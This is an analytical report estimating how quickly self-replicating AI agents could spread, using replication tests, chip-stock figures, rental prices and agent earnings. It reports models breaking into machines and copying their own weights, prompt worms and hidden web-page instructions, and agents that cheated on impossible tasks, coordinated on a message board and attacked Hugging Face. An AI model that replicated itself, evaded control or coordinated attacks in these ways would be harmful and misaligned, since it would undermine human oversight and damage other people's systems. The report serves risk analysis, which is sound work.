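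A replicator's copies must also be able to copy themselves. Air and colleagues saved the machines onto which Qwen3.5-122B-A10B had copied itself and used them to attack new targets. The success rate fell from 19 percent for the first copy to 9 percent for the second and 6 percent for the third. At these rates, the chance of completing a chain of three copies is about one in 1,000. The 6 percent figure excludes refusals, which ended 327 of the 421 runs in the third step. Only 6 of the 421 produced a working copy. The model had not refused at all in the second step, so the refusal rate is a poor guide to how a replicator would behave under other instructions.

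Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes. Both containers were usually on one server, so the weights didn't cross the Internet. In one chain that Palisade ran over the Internet, Qwen3.6-27B started on a rented machine in Canada and copied itself to others in the United States, Finland and India. The chain took 2 hours 41 minutes, or 54 minutes per copy. If the model used two bytes per parameter, it moved 54 GB each time, which would take an average speed of at least 134 Mb/s. At this model's 33 percent success rate for single copies, only one chain in 27 would make all three copies.

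### From copy time to doubling time

The rate of additions per member is the success probability $p$ divided by the time $T$ that an attempt takes. With no removals, the doubling time is therefore

$$t_{\text{double}} = \frac{0.693\,T}{p}$$

The table applies this to Palisade's 54 minutes per copy.

| Success probability | Model with this rate | Doubling time from the formula | If every attempt takes exactly 54 minutes |
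|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | Claude Opus 4 | 10 hours | 11 hours |
| 33% | GPT-5.4, Qwen3.6-27B | 1.9 hours | 2.2 hours |
| 81% | Claude Opus 4.6 | 46 minutes | 63 minutes |

The formula assumes that attempts finish at random moments, as Slammer's did. Moving and starting a model takes a fairly predictable time, so the last column assumes a fixed schedule, with the population growing by a factor of $1 + p$ each round. The two assumptions give nearly the same results at low success rates.

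Of the models in the table, only Qwen3.6-27B copied its own weights, so two hours is the best of these estimates for a model that actually copies itself. The 46-minute estimate would apply to a model as skilled as Opus 4.6 that could also copy its own weights. The estimate for the 6 percent success rate is imprecise because that rate comes from two successes in 36 runs. The 95 percent confidence interval for that rate is about 1.5 to 18 percent, which gives a doubling time between 3.4 and 40 hours.

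At these speeds, a more capable model shortens the doubling time more than a faster connection does. Raising the success rate from 6 to 81 percent shortens it about 14-fold. If moving 119 GB at 1 Gb/s takes 16 of the 54 minutes, a connection ten times as fast only cuts the cycle to about 40 minutes. Bandwidth matters more when connections are slow. Below about 300 Mb/s, moving 119 GB takes longer than Palisade's whole cycle. At 100 Mb/s, a one-terabyte model would need some 20 hours to double, even if it succeeded 81 percent of the time.

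All these doubling times are lower limits, because they are based on laboratory conditions that made spreading easy. Each of Palisade's target machines had a simple weakness, a suitable processor and no firewall or intrusion detection, and stored the login details the agent needed where it could find them. The agent also knew the machines' addresses from the start. Air and colleagues expect the main bottleneck outside the laboratory to be finding machines that an agent can reach and break into, and that are powerful enough.

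Search time adds to $T$. If each agent needed a day to find a target and succeeded a third of the time, the population would double in a little over two days.

### Other replication tests

Others had already studied Palisade's task without the break-in. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, gave 32 AI systems access to a second device and asked them to set up a separate, running copy of themselves there. Eleven succeeded at least once in ten trials. Success rose with model size, from one of ten trials at 14 billion parameters to seven of ten at 123 billion. Runs with models above 70 billion parameters had a two-hour limit, so their successful copies took no longer than that.

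In 2025 Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues published RepliBench, which divides replication into 86 tasks. They found that five leading models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication but were improving quickly. The UK's AI Security Institute reports that models did well at obtaining computing capacity but worse at copying themselves onto it and keeping their access.

The doubling formula needs the success rate per try for the whole sequence of tasks, so RepliBench scores cannot be used directly in it. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50 percent in 15 of 20 groups of tasks, but it had ten tries at each task and needed to succeed only once. If tries are independent, a success rate of 7 percent per try is enough for a score of 50 percent.

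*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence for estimating speed. The researchers released an AI-driven worm into an isolated network of 33 virtual machines resembling a company's, in 15 runs of seven days each. Five of the machines stood for computers with the graphics processors (GPUs) that a model needs. Copies on the other 28 sent their prompts to a model running elsewhere. On average the worm spread to 20.4 machines, and its longest chain reached seven generations.

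Growing from one machine to about 21 takes 4.4 doublings, so the average doubling time was 38 hours. It was probably shorter early in the week, before the worm had used up the easiest targets. About 44 percent of attempts gained full control of a machine, and 88 percent of the machines taken over received a working copy, so about 39 percent of attempts succeeded overall. With Palisade's 54 minutes, that success rate would give a doubling time of 1.6 hours.

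Bandwidth cannot explain why the worm was so much slower, because it did not move any weights in these runs. The researchers supplied the model from a shared pool of GPUs, which they warn may have made the spread faster. The worm probably spent most of its time working out a different way into each machine. The researchers had planted at least one weakness in every machine, so spread through a real network could be slower still. In a separate test of the full copy, including the model, 22 of 32 attempts worked.

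Weak hardware can slow copying much more than a weak connection. On 12 October 2026 Anthropic published tests of small open models on cheap devices such as Android TV boxes. According to volny.centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*, a smaller model with 9 billion parameters took 28 to 51 hours to get a copy running on them, and a larger one took 71 to 150 hours. At one byte per parameter, the smaller model's weights would take only 12 minutes to transfer at 100 Mb/s.

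An agent on such a device also generates text slowly. Finance.ua's *ШІ-моделі можуть навчитися самостійно поширюватися через телевізори та розумні пристрої* reports that a model running across 15 TV boxes produced 0.39 tokens (pieces of text averaging somewhat less than a word) per second. At that speed, writing 10,000 tokens of plans and commands would take about seven hours.

The smaller model got a copy running in 45 percent of attempts, and in 61 to 84 percent when each generation passed its notes to the next. If failed attempts take as long as successful ones, the notes would cut the doubling time from about two or three days to one or two. These estimates leave out the time needed to find and enter each device.

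Only one model in Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.2, completed the whole cycle. In four of five trials it put copies on all eight devices of an isolated network, and in the fifth it reached seven. But the devices were emulated and required no password, and GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server. Anthropic has not shown a model spreading among real household devices. Bonifacic calls the threat less novel than it seems in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* (2026).

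### A new session on someone else's service

Most agents consist of a program and some instructions. They send each question over the Internet to a company that runs the model, so they do not hold the model's weights themselves. A second agent needs only a copy of the program and instructions and a connection to the same service. If the copy is one megabyte, it can cross a 100 Mb/s connection in under a tenth of a second.

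*SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025) tested this lighter kind of copying. Eight models attempted five tasks, such as duplicating their own code, starting it as a new process or placing it in a neighbouring container. They passed 26 of the 40 combinations of model and task. The default limit on network traffic was about 10 MB, far too low to transfer a 119 GB model, so the results provide little evidence about whether a model can move its own weights.

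Pan and colleagues mostly chose open models for their test because a copy that relies on a company's server is not independent. If OpenAI turned off the server behind one of its models, the original agent and all its copies would stop. The company also decides how many sessions to run and for whom, and it normally charges for them.

Copying can be just as quick inside a cluster, a group of computers whose management software starts programs on request. Liu and colleagues asked agents to keep a service available in a cluster while an automatic process kept shutting down its instances. Although the instructions did not mention copying, 18 of 21 model variants started new instances of themselves in at least some runs. Because the cluster already held the files, a single command was enough, and one agent used it to raise the number of instances to 11.

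Launching copies quickly did not make them last, because most agents added instances to the same group that the automatic process was shrinking, and the process kept removing them. Only seven variants set up a separate group, which would have avoided the removals. The most successful, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did so in 70 percent of runs. Mistral Small launched new instances in every run but never set up a separate group.

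### Recruiting agents by message

A message can spread through agents that are already running, without starting new ones. In 2024 Cohen, Bitton and Nassi demonstrated this with a prompt worm, a text whose instructions lead an AI application to pass it on to others. Their worm targeted AI e-mail assistants and, as Air and colleagues explain, spread through applications that look up stored text before they answer.

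The reproduction number of such a message is the number of agents each recruit reaches, multiplied by the share of them that obey it and pass it on. In newer measurements, Liu and colleagues hid instructions in 30 web pages and had agents based on four models read them. Agents using the most resistant model followed the instructions on one page, and those using the least resistant followed them on 16. If every agent that obeyed also passed the message on, each recruit would have to reach more than 30 others to keep it spreading among agents using the most resistant model, but only two among those using the least resistant. However, the hidden instructions asked for things like passwords and registrations, and agents might be more or less willing to forward a message.

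In July 2026, agents recruited one another on a much larger scale inside OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs this from the agents' messages and records of about 1,300 runs. On 8 July, OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents to test their hacking skills. Each was supposed to work alone. Some were mistakenly given impossible tasks. While looking for a way to cheat, they discovered that they could leave messages for one another. That evening, one of them started what became the main message board.

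More than 50 agents joined within a few hours. If that means three to five hours, their number doubled every 32 to 53 minutes. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 had taken part and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. The increase from 50 to 1,200 took nearly five days, or about a day per doubling. This growth was not steadily exponential, because many newcomers arrived when OpenAI launched further sets of agents on 10 and 11 July. The growth rate therefore depended partly on how many agents were available to recruit.

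The attack on Hugging Face spread through the board much faster. Early on 11 July, agents found a weakness in the company's systems and posted it, and by the afternoon roughly 700 were taking part. METR looked separately at the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and over 90 percent of them soon joined in, some perhaps only briefly. All the agents on the board could read the same post, so recruitment did not require a chain of doublings. The time to recruit hundreds of them depended mainly on how often they checked for messages and how long they took to act.

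So many agents were willing to join that persuasion was not what limited recruitment. Tens of thousands of agents were running during the tests, but only about 1,200 used the board, so most potential recruits never received the invitation or did not respond to it. The recruits brought no machines of their own and still depended on OpenAI's. Early on 12 July, a large fraction of the runs ended at the same time, for reasons METR could not determine. These runs included all the main coordinators METR had identified, and activity against Hugging Face fell sharply.

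## How many copies the available computers can run

If the copies of an AI model doubled every two hours, one copy would become about a million in 40 hours. But every copy needs chips, so the supply of suitable machines limits how many can run. A rough estimate of the maximum is the world's stock of AI chips, multiplied by the share the copies could get and divided by the number of chips each copy occupies.

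### The stock of AI chips

AI chips vary greatly in speed, so Epoch AI measures the stock in H100-equivalents, named after the Nvidia chip that was most widely used in 2023 and 2024. Its *AI Chip Sales* explains the conversion, which compares how many 8-bit operations each chip can perform per second. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

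At the end of 2025, the world had about 20 million H100-equivalents, based on Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, which puts Google's holdings at about 5 million, or roughly a quarter of the total. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, the stock had tripled during the year, so about 13 million were new. If annual additions kept growing 2.5-fold a year, 2026 would add about 33 million, bringing the total to about 53 million. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that capacity grew 2.6-fold in the latest year, and the same growth in 2026 would bring the total to 52 million. The calculations below use 50 million.

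That number could easily be off by a factor of 1.5 in either direction. It includes chips that companies have received but not yet installed, and it leaves out smaller manufacturers. It also includes worn-out chips, but these matter little because most of the stock is less than two years old. The stock is growing faster than some forecasters expected. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, published in 2025, projected that it would reach 100 million at the end of 2027, but the current trend would bring it to about 130 million.

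### What one copy needs

A model runs at a useful speed only if its weights fit into the fast memory attached to the chips. An H100 has 80 GB of this memory. Dividing the size of the weights by 80 GB gives the minimum number of H100s, but a running copy also needs some memory for the text it is processing.

| Model | Size of weights | Chips for one copy |
|---|---|---|
| 27 billion parameters, half a byte each | 13.5 GB | One 24 GB gaming card |
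| 27 billion parameters, two bytes each | 54 GB | 1 H100 |
| 122 billion parameters, one byte each | 119 GB | 2 H100s |
| 1,000 billion parameters, one byte each | 1 TB | 16 H100s |
| 5,000 billion parameters, one byte each | 5 TB | 80 H100s |

The first two rows describe a model the size of Qwen3.6-27B, which Palisade used for its chain of copies across the Internet. The last row is hypothetical, because the companies with the most capable closed models do not publish those models' sizes.

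The chips that hold a large model also have to sit close together because they exchange results for every token. Sixteen H100s in 16 different cities could not run a one-terabyte model at a practical speed. Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* describes how larger models led manufacturers to put more memory on each chip and build fast links between chips. A rack of 72 recent Nvidia chips has about 20 TB of fast memory and works almost like a single machine. A replicator with large weights needs whole servers or racks and cannot use scattered free chips.

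H100-equivalents measure arithmetic speed, not memory, so they can give a misleading estimate of how many copies a set of chips can run. In Epoch AI's sales data, Nvidia's H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, counts as 0.15 of an H100. But it has 96 GB of memory and can hold a larger model than an H100 can.

Consumer graphics cards, which Epoch AI does not count in the stock, raise the ceiling for small models but add almost nothing for a one-terabyte model. Nvidia's data-centre division has brought in more than 80 percent of the company's revenue since 2024, so gaming cards are worth much less in total, but each one is also far cheaper than an H100. Most have 8 to 16 GB of memory, which is too little to run a 27-billion-parameter model comfortably. Ten million cards with 24 GB could hold ten million compressed copies, twice as many as a tenth of the data-centre stock could hold at one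 copy per H100. However, these cards are in homes, where people turn their machines off at night and uploads are slow.

### One copy, many agents

A single copy of the weights can run many agents at once. To produce a token, the chip has to read all the weights, which takes much longer than the arithmetic. An H100 can read about 3.35 TB per second, so it can read a 27-billion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter (27 GB) about 124 times a second. It could do the arithmetic for more than 30,000 tokens in the same time. Operators therefore run many sessions together, so that each read of the weights produces one token for every session.

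Suppose the weights take up $W$ bytes, the text of each session takes up $C$ bytes, and the chip reads $B$ bytes per second. Then $n$ sessions together produce at most

$$\frac{nB}{W + nC}$$

tokens per second. If each session takes up 1 GB, one session alone gets 120 tokens per second. Fifty sessions nearly fill the chip's memory and get 43 each, or almost 2,200 in total. The same chip does 18 times as much work, and each agent runs at about a third of the speed. Agents with long histories take up more memory, so fewer of them fit.

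The number of copies therefore has to be counted separately from the number of agents. A replicator has to transfer its weights to a new machine only once, however many agents then run there, and shutting that machine down stops all of them. The two counts are easy to confuse. *Counting AGIs* cites Tom Davidson's prediction that there would be enough chips to run 3 million copies of GPT-5 in parallel. If GPT-5's weights filled 16 H100s, 3 million sets of them would have needed 48 million chips, more than twice the stock at the end of 2025, so he was probably counting sessions.

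### Agents and workers

An October 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million frontier-model agents at once, or billions of agents based on efficient open models. The stock of computers at that time would be about 130 million H100-equivalents, or 0.8 to 4 for each frontier agent. At the same ratio, the 50 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 could run 13 to 66 million agents, and a copy of a model spread over 80 chips would serve 20 to 105 agents.

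Other estimates of the number of "AI workers" are much lower. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), a post on a personal blog, estimates 6.8 million for early 2026. One of its three methods calculates how many workers could be bought with the roughly $90 billion a year that customers were paying for AI services. Each worker writes 100 tokens per second for 40 hours a week. Epoch AI's agents can run for all 168 hours of the week, so its low estimate amounts to 5.5 billion agent-hours a week, compared with 272 million for 01.me. This 20-fold gap is partly due to growth between early 2026 and the end of 2027, and partly to the difference between what people buy and what the hardware could do.

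Measuring output in tokens gives higher numbers. Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI estimated that all of Nvidia's Blackwell chips could produce about 20 billion tokens per second if they served Kimi K2.6, according to a summary in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Kimi K2.6 is an open model with a trillion parameters, but it uses only 32 billion of them for any one token. At 100 tokens per second each, that output would support 200 million agents. In *Compute as People*, Milkweed compares work instead of tokens and finds that about half an hour on an H100 replaces an hour of expert labour. By that measure, 50 million H100-equivalents could do the work of 100 million experts at any moment, but only on tasks that models can already solve.

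The choice of method can affect the estimate more than any of the numbers used. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimates 7 million. Dividing OpenAI's computing power by that of a human brain, which some researchers put at $10^{15}$ operations per second, gives only about 100,000. Even a correct count would not measure what the workers could achieve together. Phil Trammell of Epoch AI argues that progress may depend on how well people can divide a project among millions of virtual researchers and combine the results.

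The number of copies is the safest of the three measures to use when estimating how fast a replicator can spread, because it can be calculated from the size of the weights and the memory of the chips, without judging how much an agent's work is worth.

### A tenth of a percent, one percent, ten percent

The table divides three shares of a 50-million stock by the chips each copy needs.

| Share of the stock | H100-equivalents | 27 billion parameters (1 chip) | 122 billion (2 chips) | 1,000 billion (16 chips) | 5,000 billion (80 chips) |
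|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50,000 | 50,000 copies | 25,000 | 3,100 | 600 |
| 1% | 500,000 | 500,000 copies | 250,000 | 31,000 | 6,300 |
| 10% | 5 million | 5 million copies | 2.5 million | 310,000 | 63,000 |

At two hours per doubling, a 27-billion-parameter model would fill 0.1 percent of the stock in 31 hours and 10 percent in 45.

Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the stock of computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Since 2022, 72 percent of new capacity has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China.

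Much of this capacity is for rent, but customers are already using the rented chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026), even OpenAI and Anthropic get most of their computing power from cloud companies. Together with xAI, they used 20 to 30 percent of the world's total in 2025. Demand for tokens also seems to be growing much faster than the number that chips can produce, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Some capacity is still idle at quiet times, because commercial services have to keep machines in reserve for their busiest hours. 01.me assumes that such services use half of their capacity on average. A replicator could run on the reserve machines at quiet times, but at the daily peak it would take them from paying customers.

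It is hard to see how copies could acquire ten percent of the stock by themselves. That is 5 million H100-equivalents. Google DeepMind, one of the two AI laboratories with the most computing power, had between 1 and 2.5 million at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Only someone who controlled a large share of a big cloud company's machines could supply that much.

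One percent would be 62,500 servers with eight H100s each, not far from the 75,000 machines that Slammer infected. But those machines all had the same flaw and could be reached by anyone on the Internet, and no one has shown that both are true of tens of thousands of AI servers. A tenth of a percent, or about 6,000 servers, is a more plausible limit for copies that have to break into machines or rent them one by one. This limit is a judgement, and it could be too low if there is a flaw in software that most AI servers run.

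Concentrated ownership could also help a replicator. An agent that controlled a large owner's cluster-management software would not have to take over the owner's machines one at a time. A model that its developer already runs for millions of customers would not need to search for computers. It already occupies a noticeable share of the world's chips, and the question is who decides what those chips do.

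### When the spare machines run out

Write $S$ for the stock, $\sigma$ for the share that the copies hold and $c$ for the number of chips per copy. The population is $N = \sigma S / c$, and its growth rate is

$$r_N = r_\sigma + r_S - r_c$$

where each term on the right is the growth rate of one of these quantities. While the copies are taking over spare machines, $\sigma$ can double within hours, and the other two terms are too small to notice. When no more machines are available, $r_\sigma$ falls to zero and the population can grow only as people add chips or as each copy makes do with fewer.

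The stock doubles about every nine months. A small model that doubled every two hours would reach 500,000 copies, or 1 percent of the stock, after 38 hours. If its share could then grow no further, its next doubling would take about nine months, roughly 3,300 times as long as the one before.

Better hardware and software can shorten this somewhat. Epoch AI's index of the capacity to run agents, which accounts for memory and the links between chips as well as operations, grew 4.6-fold in a year. At that rate, the number of agents running on a constant share of the stock would double every five and a half months. The cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen even faster, about 13-fold a year since 2023, but part of that decline comes from new, smaller models that match older, larger ones. A population could benefit from these only by switching to a different model, which would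 mean it was no longer copying itself.

Nobody can quickly increase the supply of chips. Besides the processor, an AI chip needs stacks of high-bandwidth memory and packaging that joins the parts. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used more than 90 percent of the world's supply of this memory and packaging in 2025. Other products use little that could be diverted, so making more AI chips requires more factories.

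Power is the next constraint. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and a data centre needs roughly twice the power of its chips, so 1 percent of the stock would need about 700 megawatts if it consisted of H100s. Newer chips use less power for the same work. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that all AI computing uses tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York State. If the stock keeps doubling every nine months, it will reach about 320 million H100-equivalents in two years. At the H100's efficiency, these would need about 450 gigawatts, close to average US electricity consumption. The trend can therefore continue only if chips keep getting more efficient.

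Money may become scarce sooner. In June 2026, Epoch AI calculated that investment by the five largest cloud companies was on course to exceed their operating cash flow by the third quarter of that year, after which they would have to borrow or use savings. Epoch AI also reports that new capacity grew roughly sixfold in 2023, and growth has slowed since then. Its *AI in 2030* nevertheless argues that current trends could last until 2030, and lists investor sentiment, regulation, chips and energy as the most credible reasons for a slowdown. The New York Times also expects growth to continue, to about 200 million AI chips worldwide at the end of 2028, ten times as many as in mid-2026, according to Chip Briefing's *Weekly*.

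### Whether AI could build the chips faster

AI might remove these limits by building factories and power stations. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), a rough research note from the institute Forethought, describes how production could accelerate once AI can do all mental work. At first, AI would direct human workers. Davidson and Hadshar guess that individual workers would become twice as productive, that better-run organisations would triple output, and that people leaving office jobs would double the number of manual workers. Together, these changes would raise physical output to about ten times today's level within a few years.

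Robots would then take over the manual work too. *The Industrial Explosion* argues that, with current physical technology, robots and the factories that make them could reproduce themselves about once a year. Nanotechnology would come after that, with machines like those whose copying speed and waste heat Freitas calculated.

Doubling every year would be extraordinary for an economy, but the chip stock is already growing faster than that. At its present pace, it would grow tenfold in two and a half years, which matches the increase from AI-directed labour. The stock can grow this fast because AI still accounts for a small share of the economy. Epoch AI estimates that spending on AI data centres, hardware and networking doubled to 1.4 percent of US GDP by the first quarter of 2026. Six more doublings would take it to 90 percent. Long before then, the supply of chips could grow only about as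 fast as the economy that produces them, which normally takes decades to double. An industrial explosion would matter at that stage because it would keep the doubling time near a year.

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, reached a similar speed by a different method. He used input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, to estimate how fast an economy could reproduce itself if labour cost nothing. Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* summarises the result as a doubling roughly every year, even with conservative assumptions and heavy regulation. The agreement between the two methods is some support for the number, although both assume that machines can replace all human labour.

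Moorhouse (2026), who reposted the interview on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion to be possible but reveals very little about how likely it is. Robot production today is far from such an explosion. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* finds that output doubles about every three years on average, with large differences between types of robot, and that it cannot rise much above this trend until new factories open. Most parts are not in short supply. The main exception is the high-precision reducer, a gearbox for robot joints, whose supply limits humanoid robot production to about 500,000 a year.

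That is 30 times the current output, so output could double nearly five times before the gearboxes ran short. This would take five years at one doubling a year, and almost fifteen at the average pace of recent years. Epoch AI expects suppliers to raise the limit in the meantime. The gearboxes are therefore a weaker objection than the time needed for the first generation of factories, which people would have to build at roughly today's speed.

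## Whether copies can pay for more copies

A population of AI agents could grow by renting machines instead of breaking into them. Each copy would sell something, pay its own rent and put the remaining income towards a machine for the next copy. The population could then grow only as fast as it earned and reinvested profits, which is usually far slower than it could transfer files.

### Profit as a growth rate

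Suppose a copy earns $E$ dollars an hour and costs $C$ an hour to run, and that starting another copy costs $F$. Its surplus, $E - C$, pays for $(E-C)/F$ new copies an hour. That is the growth rate, so

$$r = \frac{E-C}{F}, \qquad t_{\text{double}} = \frac{0.693\,F}{E-C}$$

If a machine rents for $2 an hour and every copy has to keep its rent paid a week ahead, starting a copy costs $336. If each copy earns $3 an hour, it has $1 an hour to spare, and the population doubles in 233 hours, or about 10 days. At $10 an hour, the population doubles in 29 hours. At $2 it stops growing, and below $2 it shrinks. Copies that earn $1 an hour take in enough each week to renew only half of their machines.

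When copies are close to breaking even, small changes in earnings greatly affect how fast their population grows. If each copy earns $2.10 an hour instead of $3, a drop of 30 percent, the population takes 97 days to double instead of 10.

If the starting cost is simply $h$ hours of rent, then $F = hC$ and the formula becomes

$$t_{\text{double}} = \frac{0.693\,h}{E/C - 1}$$

The doubling time depends on the ratio of earnings to rent and on how far in advance a copy must pay its rent. A population that earns one and a half times its rent doubles in 10 days whether a machine rents for $2 or $200 an hour.

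Billing by the hour would remove most of the delay, because the main cost of a new copy would then be the machine time used in copying. At 54 minutes per attempt, with two in three attempts failing, that comes to about $5.40 per successful copy. Copies earning $3 an hour would then double in number in under four hours if money were the only limit. Late payment slows growth, because a new copy has to pay rent before its first income arrives. If customers paid two weeks after the work was done, the 10 days would become five weeks.

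Copies can also multiply faster if they pool their money. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of AI systems that pay for their own operation, describes copies that share one wallet and copies that each keep their own. A large population with a shared wallet can rent a new machine whenever the pool reaches $336. A copy saving alone at $1 an hour needs 14 days to save that much, so a population with separate wallets doubles every 14 days, compared with every 10 days for one that shares.

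### What a machine costs to rent

Two dollars an hour is now a low price for renting an H100. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October an index of actual transactions at neoclouds, companies that mainly rent out AI chips, stood at $2.74, while the median advertised price among 34 providers was $3.53. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated October 2026) found offers from $1.49 to $6.98. These include capacity that Amazon sells only in advance, at $5.97 an hour per H100, or about $1,000 for a week.

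The table shows how long a population would take to double at three rents, each payable a week ahead.

| Earnings per copy | Rent of $2.00 | Rent of $2.74 | Rent of $3.53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 an hour | 10 days | 51 days | Shrinks |
| $5 an hour | 3 days | 6 days | 12 days |
| $10 an hour | 29 hours | 44 hours | 64 hours |

These rents are for a single H100, which is enough for a model with 27 billion parameters. A one-terabyte model needs 16 H100s. At $2.74 an hour for each, it costs $44 an hour to run and about $7,400 to start. The hypothetical five-terabyte model would cost about $37,000 to start.

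Other chips can be cheaper or more expensive. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* tracks the prices that 75 providers post. In November 2026 the median hourly price was $5.45 for the newest chips, $1.60 for those released from 2020 to 2023, and $1.06 for older ones. The middle group includes the H100 and several weaker models. Akamai, a cloud company, lists a card with 96 GB of memory at $3.00 an hour and small ones from 52 cents in its *Preisgestaltung für Cloud GPU*.

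Chips normally become cheaper to rent as they age, but in 2026 they became more expensive. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites figures from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz showing that rents had risen since January by 35 percent for the H100, 120 percent for the newer B200 and 160 percent for the H200. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* attributes a 40 percent rise in H100 rents in the spring to a sudden increase in demand from AI companies and users of open models. A growing population of copies would add to that demand and raise the rent it has to pay.

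### What AI agents have earned

In 2025 the evidence on whether an AI could support itself consisted mostly of tests of separate steps. RepliBench's tasks, for example, include buying computing capacity from a cloud provider and passing the identity checks that financial services require. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time on 11 of the benchmark's 20 groups of tasks, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time. Obtaining money was among the steps that models did best. But the tasks were simplified versions of the real ones, and a model that can rent a server when it has the money may not be able to earn enough to keep renting it.

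Since then, several groups have let agents run whole businesses. The best known began as a small fridge in the lunchroom of Anthropic's San Francisco office. *Project Vend* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how a Claude model chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers, who were Anthropic staff. The first version lost money, partly because staff persuaded it to sell tungsten cubes far below cost. With newer models, better tools and a rule that the agent must check prices and delivery times before making an offer, the business expanded to three cities and few weeks ended in a loss.

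This is the best result an AI shopkeeper has had with real customers, but the shop was still far from supporting itself. People delivered the goods and stacked the shelves. They also approved each purchase, because Anthropic gave the model no access to payments, and they had to stop it from signing an illegal contract for onions and from hiring a guard for less than the minimum wage. The customers were colleagues who found the shop amusing. Anthropic's account omits the cost of running the models, so even the profitable weeks may not have covered that cost.

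Andon Labs, which built the shop with Anthropic, moved on to AI-run stores and cafés within a year (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*). Its San Francisco store, Andon Market, opened on 1 April 2026 under Luna, an agent that runs on Claude models. Andon Labs gave Luna $100,000, a bank card and instructions to make a profit. Luna chose the goods, set the prices and hired the staff.

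etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reports that the AI-run store took in roughly $20,000 in about five months, and that the AI alone cost about the same. Revenue and AI costs were therefore each about $5.50 an hour, before the store paid for goods, wages or rent. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* reports a loss of $62,000 after four months, while etailment reports just over $60,000 remaining after five. One of the two outlets has probably confused the money lost with the money remaining.

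Some of this loss comes from running a physical shop, since an agent working online would not have to pay the $7,500 monthly lease. But Luna also made poor decisions, such as asking $48 for a book that normally sells for $25. It approved every request for time off, even when that left nobody to open the shop. Andon Labs obtained the permits. Luna wrote an attendance policy but lost track of it, and The Free Press Journal's *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* reports that Andon Labs had to prompt Luna to deal with an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts.

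A Stockholm café run by an AI agent called Mona has also failed to make a profit. Most days it makes fewer than ten sales, and on many of those days the model's tokens cost at least as much as the café takes in, according to Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*.

Simulations remove the lease and the human helpers, and allow a direct comparison with people. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test, designed by Andon Labs, in which an agent runs a vending machine business for a simulated year, dealing with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and refund requests. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would end the year with about $63,000. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that when three leading models ran competing machines in a version of this test, the best, Claude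 Opus 5, finished with an average of $11,182. The competition makes the two figures hard to compare exactly, but *Business Arena* (2026), in which an agent runs an import shop using real supplier data from Alibaba.com, also found that the best model made much less than strategies designed by people.

Agents could also earn money by freelancing, which doesn't require a shop. Qu and colleagues cite the Remote Labor Index, a 2025 test based on real freelance projects such as architectural drawings and game development. Even leading agents completed only about 2.5 percent of the projects to a professional standard. At that rate, an agent makes an average of 40 attempts to produce one project that a client would pay for. If each attempt uses $10 of computing, the successful project has to bring in $400 to break even. Newer models would probably do better, but the test gives agents the work, while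 a freelancer also has to find clients and persuade them to pay.

Agents that chose their own way to make money online have earned very little. Qu and colleagues mention one that published more than 2,000 blog posts and made about $200 in a week. In *OpenLife* (2026), six agents ran for months without set tasks. One compiled its essays into a short book, and on day 85 a stranger bought a copy for $5, the first income any of the six had earned on its own.

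| Agent | Money | Per hour of operation |
|---|---|---|
| Essay-writing agent, 85 days | $5 in sales | A quarter of a cent |
| Blog-writing agent, one week | $200 in income | $1.20 |
| Claude Opus 5, simulated vending, one year | $11,182 final balance | $1.30 |
| Strong human strategy, simulated vending, one year | $63,000 final balance | $7.20 |
| Luna's store, about five months | $20,000 in sales | $5.50, all of it needed to pay for the AI |

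None of the agents in the table earned a surplus over $2.74 an hour, the rent for one H100. The comparison is a little unfair, because one H100 can serve about fifty agents that use a 27-billion-parameter model. If all fifty had paying work, they could cover the rent by earning less than six cents an hour each, and even the blog writer earned twenty times that. However, the agents that ran the shops used much more capable and expensive models, whose weights they could not have copied.

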